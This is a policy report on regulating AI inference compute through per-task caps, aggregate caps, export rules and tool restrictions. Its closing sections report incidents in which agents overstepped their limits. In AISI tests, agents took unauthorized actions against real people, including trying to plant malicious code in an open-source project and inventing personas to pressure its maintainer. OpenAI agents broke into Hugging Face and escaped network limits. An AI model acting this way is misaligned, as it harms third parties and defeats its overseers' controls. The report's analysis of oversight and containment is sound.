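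Gains from larger inference budgets are uneven outside cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five other benchmarks. Each task had five runs in which the model was told whether each answer was right and five in which it was not. The table compares each benchmark's usual budget, or the top of its usual range, with the larger budget they allowed.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
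|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems and varied greatly between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they were not.

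The clearest case of expensive inference comes from unsolved mathematics. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a set of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open that August. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked without human help and had to submit a formal proof or disproof for a program to check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

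Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. The model solved five of the 68 in at least one attempt. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
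| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The model solved problems #74 and #126 on every attempt but failed all 172 attempts at 56 other problems. Its average success rate of 3% in the original run is therefore a poor predictor of its chance of solving any particular problem.

A cap of $300 on all work on a problem would have ruled out three of the five. A cap on each attempt would have been much weaker. On #74, two of the six attempts succeeded for less than $100, which suggests that about one in three attempts would succeed under a $100 cap. By the formula, four such attempts would have an 80% chance of at least one success, for no more than $400 in total. Six attempts are too few for an exact figure, and a model that knew it had only $100 might have worked differently, but someone who could start again after each failure would probably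 have solved the problem.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. OpenAI solved many of them in a release of over 700 proofs that month. Failure under a $300 limit in September was a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of October, though OpenAI's release does not show how much of the difference was due to inference.

### What counts as one task

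The simplest definition treats a task as one session, from the user's opening request to the end of that conversation or run. Providers can apply this definition automatically, but users can easily evade the cap by saving the model's notes and continuing in a new session.

Agents already split long runs into shorter stretches connected by summaries. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, which included runs of 10 million tokens, the software replaced the earlier part of the running text with a summary written by the model whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A user who closes a session and pastes the summary into a new one does the same thing, except that the token count goes back to zero.

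A stricter permit could define a task as all the inference that contributes to one intended result, across sessions, copies of the model and accounts, including failed attempts. Failed attempts have to count because they are part of the inference used to get a successful one. For training, *Keep the Future Human* does not count trial models that a person discards towards the total for the model that the developer keeps. A similar exemption for discarded answers would make a per-task cap almost meaningless.

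The strict definition treats all work toward one intended result as a single task. It rightly counts a 32-step attack on a network as one task, even if the attacker gives each step its own session. But it would also give a company that spends a year writing an accounting program a single allowance for the whole year's work. The regulator therefore needs to define when a task ends. One possibility is the point at which a person examines the result and decides what to do next. Writing the accounting program in ten pieces, with a review after each, would then count as ten tasks, while an agent that completed all ten unsupervised would be doing one. This rule suits honest users fairly well, but an attacker can also review each step, in which case the cap only adds to his work.

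Notes carried between sessions raise a similar question about which compute counts toward the cap. If an agent picks up its own summary from yesterday, the tokens it used yesterday should count, but a mathematician who uses a published lemma should not be charged for the compute another model used to find it. Osogami points out that one agent may retrieve another's stored results without knowing where they came from. A workable rule would count the compute used to produce notes that the same user carries forward without human review, and ignore all other earlier compute. Someone could still escape this rule by training the model on answers that took a lot of compute to produce, because it would then need little compute to produce later ones.

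Inference by several agents working on one goal is easy to cap when a single program starts them all. Epoch's agent, for example, could delegate work to subagents, and one $300 budget covered the whole attempt. Osogami suggests that agents without a central controller report their actions to each other, so that each can track the size of the joint effort. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

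The hardest case for a provider is a user who spreads a task over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats from users. If a hundred accounts each make one attempt at a task with a 2% success rate, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, and none of them comes near the cap. The provider would have to link the accounts by checking identities or noticing that they are asking for the same thing.

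Enforcing a per-task cap requires somebody to know what the computation is for. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) makes the same point about proposals to count deployment compute towards a model's regulatory threshold, and considers this counting more intrusive than watching for large training runs. A per-task cap is most practical where the permit holder runs the agent itself, because it then starts every copy and knows the goal. A developer does this in its own research, or in a product that takes an assignment and returns a finished result. A company that sells raw access to a model sees only separate requests, and can realistically enforce little more than a limit per session.

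### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as methods improve. In AISI's corporate network test, with the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. AISI also estimated that, at a fixed 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, models under the same cap could reliably complete tasks nearly six times as long after one year.

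McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the progress consisted of solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, although on four of six benchmarks newer models also needed fewer output tokens for tasks they could solve. But AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

The AISI figures compare successive models, so they would apply in full to a general rule that set the same token limit for every model. A cap in a permit for one named model will probably weaken more slowly, because the parameters stay the same unless the holder retrains them, and only the software around the model and people's skill in using it change. This is a reason to set a separate cap for each model instead of legislating one number for all.

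Another problem with a cap in money is that prices change. If the price per token halves, $300 buys twice as many tokens, and AISI expects falling prices to make large budgets accessible to more people. But a more capable model can cost more per token. GPT-6 Astra cost about twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the Erdős experiment, so a cap in dollars would have allowed only about half as many tokens on Astra. The cap would have been looser in practice only if Astra needed fewer than half as many tokens for the same result.

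Epoch ran into this problem itself. OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so the software that enforced the $300 limit used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by excluding a disproof that had cost $405. The wrong prices had nearly doubled the cap by accident. A developer could deliberately evade a cap in money by charging itself less for internal use. The regulator could prevent that by writing a fixed price list into the permit, but for a single model this amounts to a token cap with an extra calculation.

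### The cost to long legitimate work

Most people would never notice a cap of 50 million tokens per task. HealthBench results suggest that doctors would lose nothing measurable, and AISI's figures suggest that an hour of skilled work takes only millions of tokens. The cap would affect the longest projects. In Epoch's MirrorCode test, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. The cap would have stopped the largest run after about a twentieth of its tokens.

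In mathematics, a cap could rule out the results people most want. Problem #1 in the Erdős set dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Both of GPT-6 Astra's disproofs cost more than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of solving a problem in their set at about $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open question. A mathematics department might well agree and resent a rule against spending the money.

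It is difficult to write a cap that stops cyberattacks without restricting mathematics. AISI finds that extra inference helps most where an agent can check its own work, and names code, cybersecurity and mathematics as the main examples. A low cap restricts all three. It would hinder attackers, but also defenders who search their own software for flaws.

One remedy is to allow more inference under safer conditions. A regulator could set a much higher cap for runs in sealed environments without network access, like those Epoch's agents worked in. This would accommodate most pure mathematics and some programming. It would be less suitable for work whose results are dangerous in themselves, since an agent can look for flaws in a copy of a program offline.

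Another option is to treat the cap as a point for review. Osogami would let an agent that reaches its limit consult a human and continue under careful supervision. Under a permit, the agent could stop at 50 million tokens, and a responsible employee could read a summary of the work, record the reason for continuing and release another 50 million. This would interrupt the mathematician briefly every day or so. The burden would be heavier for a company with thousands of long runs a day, and its employees would be under pressure to approve everything. The regulator would therefore need to see the records and check a sample of the approvals against what the agents had done.

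## Caps on total inference

An aggregate cap limits the total inference compute that one permit holder or customer uses across all its tasks. The regulator does not have to decide where one task ends and the next begins, or find out what anyone is working on. But an aggregate cap barely restricts any single use of a model.

### Total, rate and installed chips

A regulator can write the cap as a total over some period, as a rate, or as a number of installed chips. The table gives roughly the same limit in all three forms. It assumes Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, running at an average of 40% of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

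| Version | Example | What the holder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days | Use the whole allowance in one day, on thirty times as many chips |
| Rate | 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second | Run at the limit for years |
| Installed chips | 757 H100s | Get more out of the chips than the regulator assumed |

A provider's billing records may be enough to check a cap on total inference, while a cap on the rate of inference needs continuous measurement. A cap on the number of chips is the easiest to check, since an inspector can walk through the building and count them. But the count shows only the most computation the chips could do, not how heavily they are used or whether they are running an old model or training a new one.

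### Copies and capability

Whenever a language model processes a token, it performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. (Active parameters are the ones the model uses for that token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total.) If a model has N active parameters and each copy writes s tokens per second, one copy needs 2Ns operations per second. A rate cap of R therefore allows this many copies at once:

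n = R ÷ (2Ns)

One copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating 50 tokens per second, needs 10¹³ operations per second, so a cap of 10¹⁷ allows 10,000 copies. Halving the cap would reduce that to 5,000, but each copy would be as capable as before, because it would have the same parameters and tools and no limit on how long it could work on a task. One copy could generate 50 million tokens in less than twelve days, using a ten-thousandth of the original cap. AISI estimates that 50 million tokens is usually enough for a cyber task that would take a human about 14 hours.

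An aggregate cap is more useful where the harm grows with the number of copies, as in fraud against a million people at once or a laboratory that runs thousands of automated researchers. It can also limit repeated attempts at one task, but only if it is so low that it would shut down most ordinary services. Suppose a hundred million people each use 10,000 tokens of a chatbot a day. Together they use 10¹² tokens, and a 50-million-token project adds only one part in 20,000, so no cap on the company's total could allow the chatbot and rule out the project.

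A cap on each customer works better, because few customers need much inference. But it has the same weakness as a per-task cap, since a customer can open several accounts. Any aggregate cap also gives permit holders a reason to use smaller models. A holder that replaces its model with one a tenth the size can run ten times as many copies under the same cap, which makes distillation more attractive.

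### Aguirre's rate limit

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network and a limit on the rate at which an AI system may perform inference. He uses "system" to mean connected neural networks together with their other software. His example rate limit, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, is the peak output of about 50,000 H100s at eight-bit precision. It would allow about ten million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model above to run at once.

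A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would not constrain a criminal running a few agents. Aguirre wants to prevent runaway superintelligence, and he concedes that his limits "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems". He needs the separate cap on training because a cluster running at the inference limit would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

The limit applies to a system, not a company, so one company could run several unconnected systems, each at the full rate. Someone would have to judge whether the systems were really unconnected. Aguirre's accounting rules in *Keep the Future Human* lean towards treating them as connected, because an earlier computation that could have affected a result counts towards it unless there is clear reason to believe the two are independent.

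Those rules also cover distillation. The compute behind an answer includes the training compute of every network that helped to produce it, and the training compute of a new model includes the compute behind its training data. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers would therefore have all of the teacher's training compute added to its own, usually giving it a higher total than the teacher. Earlier compute is excluded only where a human has significantly changed the material. This is stricter than counting only the student's own training run, but it requires records of where each piece of training data came from, which rarely exist for text copied from the web.

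### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models would stay in service, including some above the 10²⁴ limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that by the paper's figures took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

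The plan does not cap inference directly. Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run. They say that if a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference already existed, governments would have to control both training and inference, and controls on inference would need "more invasive measures". Their proposal therefore depends on how dangerous existing models are when the agreement begins. They concede that OpenAI's reasoning models, which made heavy inference worthwhile, may be an early sign that AI development will rely less on large training runs, but they think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

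It does cap installed chips. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak eight-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about nine days and 10²⁴ in two and a half years. An unmonitored owner could therefore complete a training run that needed approval, but could not complete a prohibited one quickly. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a 100-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens per second. Better algorithms would make the limit looser. At the historical rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the cap would have to fall to fewer than two H100s after two years to stay equally strict.

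Inspectors at monitored facilities would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would also verify that approved training runs used only permitted methods, such as those on a whitelist. The coalition would restrict research that makes frontier models more capable, so that developers could not make up for smaller training runs with better algorithms.

Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, is difficult to regulate under any scheme based on FLOP. A post-training run that uses 1% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 takes 4 × 10²² FLOP, which would put it in the monitored range. A run that uses 0.1% would fall below that range. But if the regulator adds the new run to the model's earlier training, even the smallest update to DeepSeek-R1 is above the prohibition threshold. The regulator has to choose between letting small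 updates accumulate and freezing the larger existing models.

Distilled models raise the same difficulty. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than the 10²² at which monitoring would start. If only that run counted, the student would need no approval, even if its teacher had taken a thousand times as much compute. Aguirre's way of counting would put the student over the threshold. Scher and colleagues warn more generally that an innovation that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement and might come with little notice.

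### The American rule on remote computing

The closest thing to an aggregate cap in force is a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it took effect on November 19, 2026. As an interim final rule, it has legal force while the bureau collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

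The bureau already required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), those companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers. The new rule aims to deny certain foreign companies the computing power needed for "training or running" advanced models. It concerns hardware and applies equally whichever model the customer trains or runs.

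A company needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides or will provide, to or for covered companies, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". In this report, a covered company is one that is headquartered, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group.

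The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but it never came into use. It would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, more than twice the threshold.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the threshold triggers a license requirement rather than an outright ban. The bureau will review applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that the bureau is open to granting licenses, although it has not explained what factors it will consider. Covered companies that want to buy such chips directly still face a presumption of denial in most cases, so a license to rent the chips out is now easier to get than a license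 to sell them.

The figure is a threshold, not a condition, so it does not limit how much computing a licensed data centre may supply. The bureau could set an aggregate cap in the license, for example by allowing the data centre to supply up to 20,000,000 TPP to a named customer, for inference only.

**Linked data centres.** The bureau adds up the chips at one data centre or across "linked" ones. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and that a digital connection is enough. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing 1,500 chips between two buildings that work as one. But the bureau counts the chips at unlinked data centres separately, so a covered company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten independent operators without crossing the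 threshold.

That arrangement would suit inference better than training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, and exchanging them across ten sites is slow and would probably make the sites count as linked. For inference, each site can run its own copies of the model and answer its own requests. The customer would still have to be careful about balancing workloads between sites, because Morrison Foerster lists this among the things that linked data centres do.

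An older provision, which has no TPP threshold, covers some smaller arrangements. The bureau now says that since 2023 exporters have needed a license if a covered company buys the chips, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The bureau has invited companies that understood the provision differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's account of past deployments contestable.

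The threshold applies to the computing capacity that covered companies can use, regardless of how long they use it. If 1,000 H100s serve a Chinese company for an hour, their combined TPP is over the threshold. If 700 serve it for a year, they stay below it, although they may do six thousand times as much work. It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined. WilmerHale describes counting all the access that covered companies receive at a data centre, while Katten writes of supply to "a" covered company and advises operators to track compute for each customer group. Two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would be over the limit on the first reading and well under it on the second.

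A subsidiary in Singapore counts as a customer under the rule if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble also extends the requirement to data centres whose customers are from elsewhere but train models for a covered company, take part in such training, or provide models to one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the same interpretation.

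The part about providing models could apply very widely. A Japanese company might rent 2,000 H100s in Tokyo and sell access to its model worldwide, including to one firm in Shanghai. If all 2,000 chips count, the data centre needs a license because of that single subscriber, but if only the share that serves Shanghai counts, it almost certainly does not. It is also debatable whether a company "provides" a model when it answers requests over the internet and keeps the parameters to itself.

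**Chips already in place.** If a data centre starts to supply covered companies above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license, even though no chip has moved. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, whether or not they took part in the original export. Data centres that already supplied covered companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date (until about February 17, 2027) to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not say which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. Legal 500 adds that it is unclear what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer.

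**Recommender systems.** No license is necessary if covered companies use the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network. The software must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest commercial products", services or content, and the supplier must file details with the bureau. The exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, code or other new content. Katten noticed that the regulation's exemption contradicts the preamble, which allows data centres that serve recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requires a license.

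The exemption is the only part of the rule that depends on what the chips are used for. It also gives covered companies a motive to describe other work as recommendation. Both kinds of work can run on the same chips, so somebody has to check the software.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. This rule would not stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia, though the company would need a license to rent them in Malaysia. The legal basis is also uncertain, because the rule departs from the bureau's old guidance on cloud computing. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported the remote-access bill that the House passed in January. That bill has not become law.

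### What 12 million TPP can do

Dividing 12,000,000 by eight bits gives 1.5 million trillion, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸, eight-bit operations per second at peak. At 40% of peak, the chips perform 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 5 × 10²² a day. A company just under the threshold would need the following times to train models of different sizes.

| Training run | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about the scale of DeepSeek-R1) | 77 days |
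| 10²⁵ FLOP (the European threshold) | 190 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the former American reporting threshold) | Over 5 years |

With sixteen-bit numbers, each run would take about twice as long, because a chip performs about half as many operations per second as it does with eight-bit numbers. The TPP would stay the same, because it is operations per second multiplied by bit length.

The same chips could at best process 3 million tokens per second when running inference on a model with 100 billion active parameters, since 6 × 10¹⁷ divided by 2 × 10¹¹ is 3 × 10⁶. That is enough for 60,000 copies generating 50 tokens per second each, or for about 5,000 tasks of 50 million tokens every day. Actual output would be lower, perhaps by a large factor, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory as it generates text, and this often takes longer than the calculations.

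Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory. Under the limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set in January for exports to China and Macau, an advanced chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can fetch data, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A regulator who wanted to limit inference in particular would have good reason to count bandwidth as well as TPP.

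Training and inference can use the same chips, so a cap on chips can separate them only by time. A large training run takes months, while inference can start on the first day. The regulator could therefore allow only short leases, since chips running just below the threshold for 30 days would perform at most 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. But developers save their progress during training, so they could move a half-trained model to another data centre when the lease ended.

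Lowering the cap does not separate training from inference much better. To stop a company from repeating a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's within a year, the regulator would have to limit it to about 160 H100s. In the ideal case, those could still run over 12,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model. Running a dangerous model takes far less hardware than training one. An aggregate cap on chips therefore mainly limits training, and restricts inference only for organizations that want to run a model on an enormous scale.

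### How a regulator could check

Reports on data-centre hardware are the most mature method. The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Exporters who use that exception must report monthly. Their reports must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose chip imports and electricity use.

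Reports like these can be used to estimate the most computation a data centre could perform, and its electricity use gives some idea of how busy the chips are. The reports hardly affect users' privacy because they include no prompts or answers, though companies may not want competitors to learn how many chips they own. They are less useful when an owner hides chips. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips by combining supply-chain records, power monitoring, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers.

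Under the November rule, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply it, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten advises data centres to ask customers whether they intend to train models, to forbid resale to covered companies, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate.

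Data centres can already make these checks on customers, though the process is laborious. The checks work best on customers whose ownership is public, and less well on shell companies or chains of resellers. They are more intrusive than hardware reports because a data centre may have to disclose who owns its customers to a supplier with interests of its own. A customer's statement about how it will use the chips is only as reliable as the customer, unless someone inspects the work run on them.

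One possible design for the built-in control that Aguirre describes puts an operation counter inside the chip. When the count reaches the allowance, the chip slows down or stops until its owner enters a code that only the regulator can issue. The regulator learns how much computing each owner has asked for but nothing about its content, so in principle this design could protect privacy rather well.

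Metering is much less mature than reporting. Scher and colleagues include tamper-resistant controls of this sort among the things the coalition would have to develop. They describe remote attestation, in which a chip proves over a network what it is running, as at an early stage, and warn that owners could decline to update their chips' software. An owner also has unlimited time to open a chip and interfere with its counter. Whoever issues the codes could switch off any data centre by withholding them, including one that a hospital or a rival government relies on.

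A simple meter counts operations but does not record whether they train a model or run one, so a cap on inference alone needs some further check.

The pattern of communication between chips can help inspectors distinguish training from inference. During training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange large amounts of data after each update. Inference uses small groups of chips that work independently, and their load rises and falls with the number of requests. Inspectors could see this difference in the network traffic without reading its content. An owner who knew what inspectors were looking for could make training look like inference, but this would slow the training down.

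Inference leaves a model's parameters unchanged, which makes a stronger test possible. An inspector could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameters (a short code that reveals nothing about them but changes if any of them does) and compare it with one taken later. The inspector must also confirm that the fingerprint belongs to the model actually running, and could do so by rerunning a random sample of logged requests on the declared model and checking that the answers match. Small numerical differences between chips complicate the comparison, and the inspector would see users' requests unless the test took place inside a sealed system.

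Scher and colleagues think reliable checks currently require inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information, and that a government could misuse centralized, closely monitored data centres. A company might tolerate such access from its own government under a permit, but it is a lot to ask China or the United States to let the other's inspectors into the buildings where its most valuable models run.

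Even a perfect test would leave a gap, because inference is often a stage in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters. The attempts can run in one building and the adjustments in another. An inspector could correctly find that the first building runs only inference, even though it might be doing most of the computation for training the next model.

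## Restrictions on tools

A tool restriction is a permit condition that limits which tools the holder may connect to a model, who may use them through the model, or which uses need a person's approval. It does not limit running time or attempts. A chatbot without tools can only write text for somebody to read, but if its operator connects it to a network and a bank account, it can also write to strangers, log in to other companies' computers and buy things.

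A tool restriction requires the permit holder to ensure that certain requests from the model fail, whatever the model writes. The permit holder does this by configuring the scaffold, which carries out the model's requests, and the surrounding network.

### Four forms

A regulator can forbid a tool, allow only listed tools, require a person's approval for each use, or reserve a tool or function for vetted users.

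| Form | Example of a permit term | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool | The holder may not connect the model to the controls of a power grid | Misses tools that nobody thought of |
| Listed tools only | The model may use a calculator, a stored copy of the web and one named database | Blocks harmless new tools until the regulator adds them |
| Approval for each use | An employee must confirm every payment | People stop reading the requests when there are too many |
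| Reserved tool or function | Only vetted security firms may use the model to write code that exploits software flaws | Depends on the vetting, and on customers guarding their accounts |

For a model that could do serious damage, a list of allowed tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it excludes any tool the regulator forgot about, which a list of forbidden tools would let the model use. The drawback is that it frustrates people who want to try something new.

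Requiring approval for each use works for rare and weighty actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals would occupy one employee for more than eight hours. A lighter condition requires approval only when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of Astra, the model released as GPT-6 Astra, and pauses a task that may go beyond what the user authorized. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may review the action and let the task continue. For customers who connect through their own software, the task stops.

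### Refusals and filters

A permit should distinguish tool restrictions from two other ways developers can prevent dangerous uses. Refusal training changes the model's parameters so that it tends to decline dangerous requests. Filters, such as the classifiers Anthropic added to Fable 5, are separate software that blocks requests or answers that look dangerous.

Suppose a user asks an agent to break into a hospital's server. Refusal training may fail to make the model decline, and a filter may fail to detect the attack. A tool restriction still prevents the break-in if it leaves the agent with no connection to the hospital's network.

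Refusals do not stop every disallowed request. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past the refusals within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore also uses filters and monitors suspicious accounts, and an attacker would have to get past those too.

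Tool restrictions do not limit what a model can write. A model without tools can still explain to a person how to make a weapon, so refusals and filters remain necessary. A tool restriction also works only as well as the isolation that enforces it.

### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

The best evidence on what a tool adds to a model's risk comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access so they could download software for the task. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities.

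In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
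|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs, but those runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, so a fifth probably overstates how often the model would overstep unaided.

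The exercise compared two simulated networks, not runs with and without internet access, so it cannot show whether access made the models more inclined to misbehave. But access did determine whom they could harm. An agent in a sealed network could have formed the same plan but would have had no maintainer to deceive. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" once he knew that the internet was open and the classifiers were off, but he was surprised that AISI had put no restrictions on the network.

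AISI also points out that in several runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and that a nearly impossible task may push a model towards less acceptable methods. This can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

It is less clear what the agents had been told. AISI says it gave no specific instruction against using the open internet or deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reports that, according to OpenAI, both of its agents' actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. The two statements may refer to different instructions. If OpenAI's statement is right, the instruction did not stop GPT-5.6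 Sol from using a working connection in forbidden ways. A permit that required only a warning in the prompt would therefore not usefully restrict a tool.

Better training might make restrictions less necessary. OpenAI built a test with very hard or impossible tasks and tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but it comes from one simulated test that OpenAI ran itself. AISI is tightening its restrictions rather than relying on training. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each cyber evaluation, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

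### OpenAI's pauses on work with tools

OpenAI has twice stopped work on its own models based on which tools they could use. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then halted inference on its research clusters wherever a frontier model "could execute code or use tools that could access the internet". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

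The September pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its network access. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and completed more security tests, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). Tests during the pause revealed further weaknesses in OpenAI's isolation. OpenAI also abandoned training the model involved, even though the training process had already correctly penalized the agent's action.

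The September wording would cause trouble as a permit condition. It is unclear whether "with tool-use" applies to all three activities or only to inference, as Rediff reads it. A company that trained a model on plain text, without tools, would breach the condition under only one of these readings. An inspector also could not tell from "defined broadly" whether a calculator counts. The July wording is better because an inspector can check whether a run could execute code or reach the internet without having to prove that it did.

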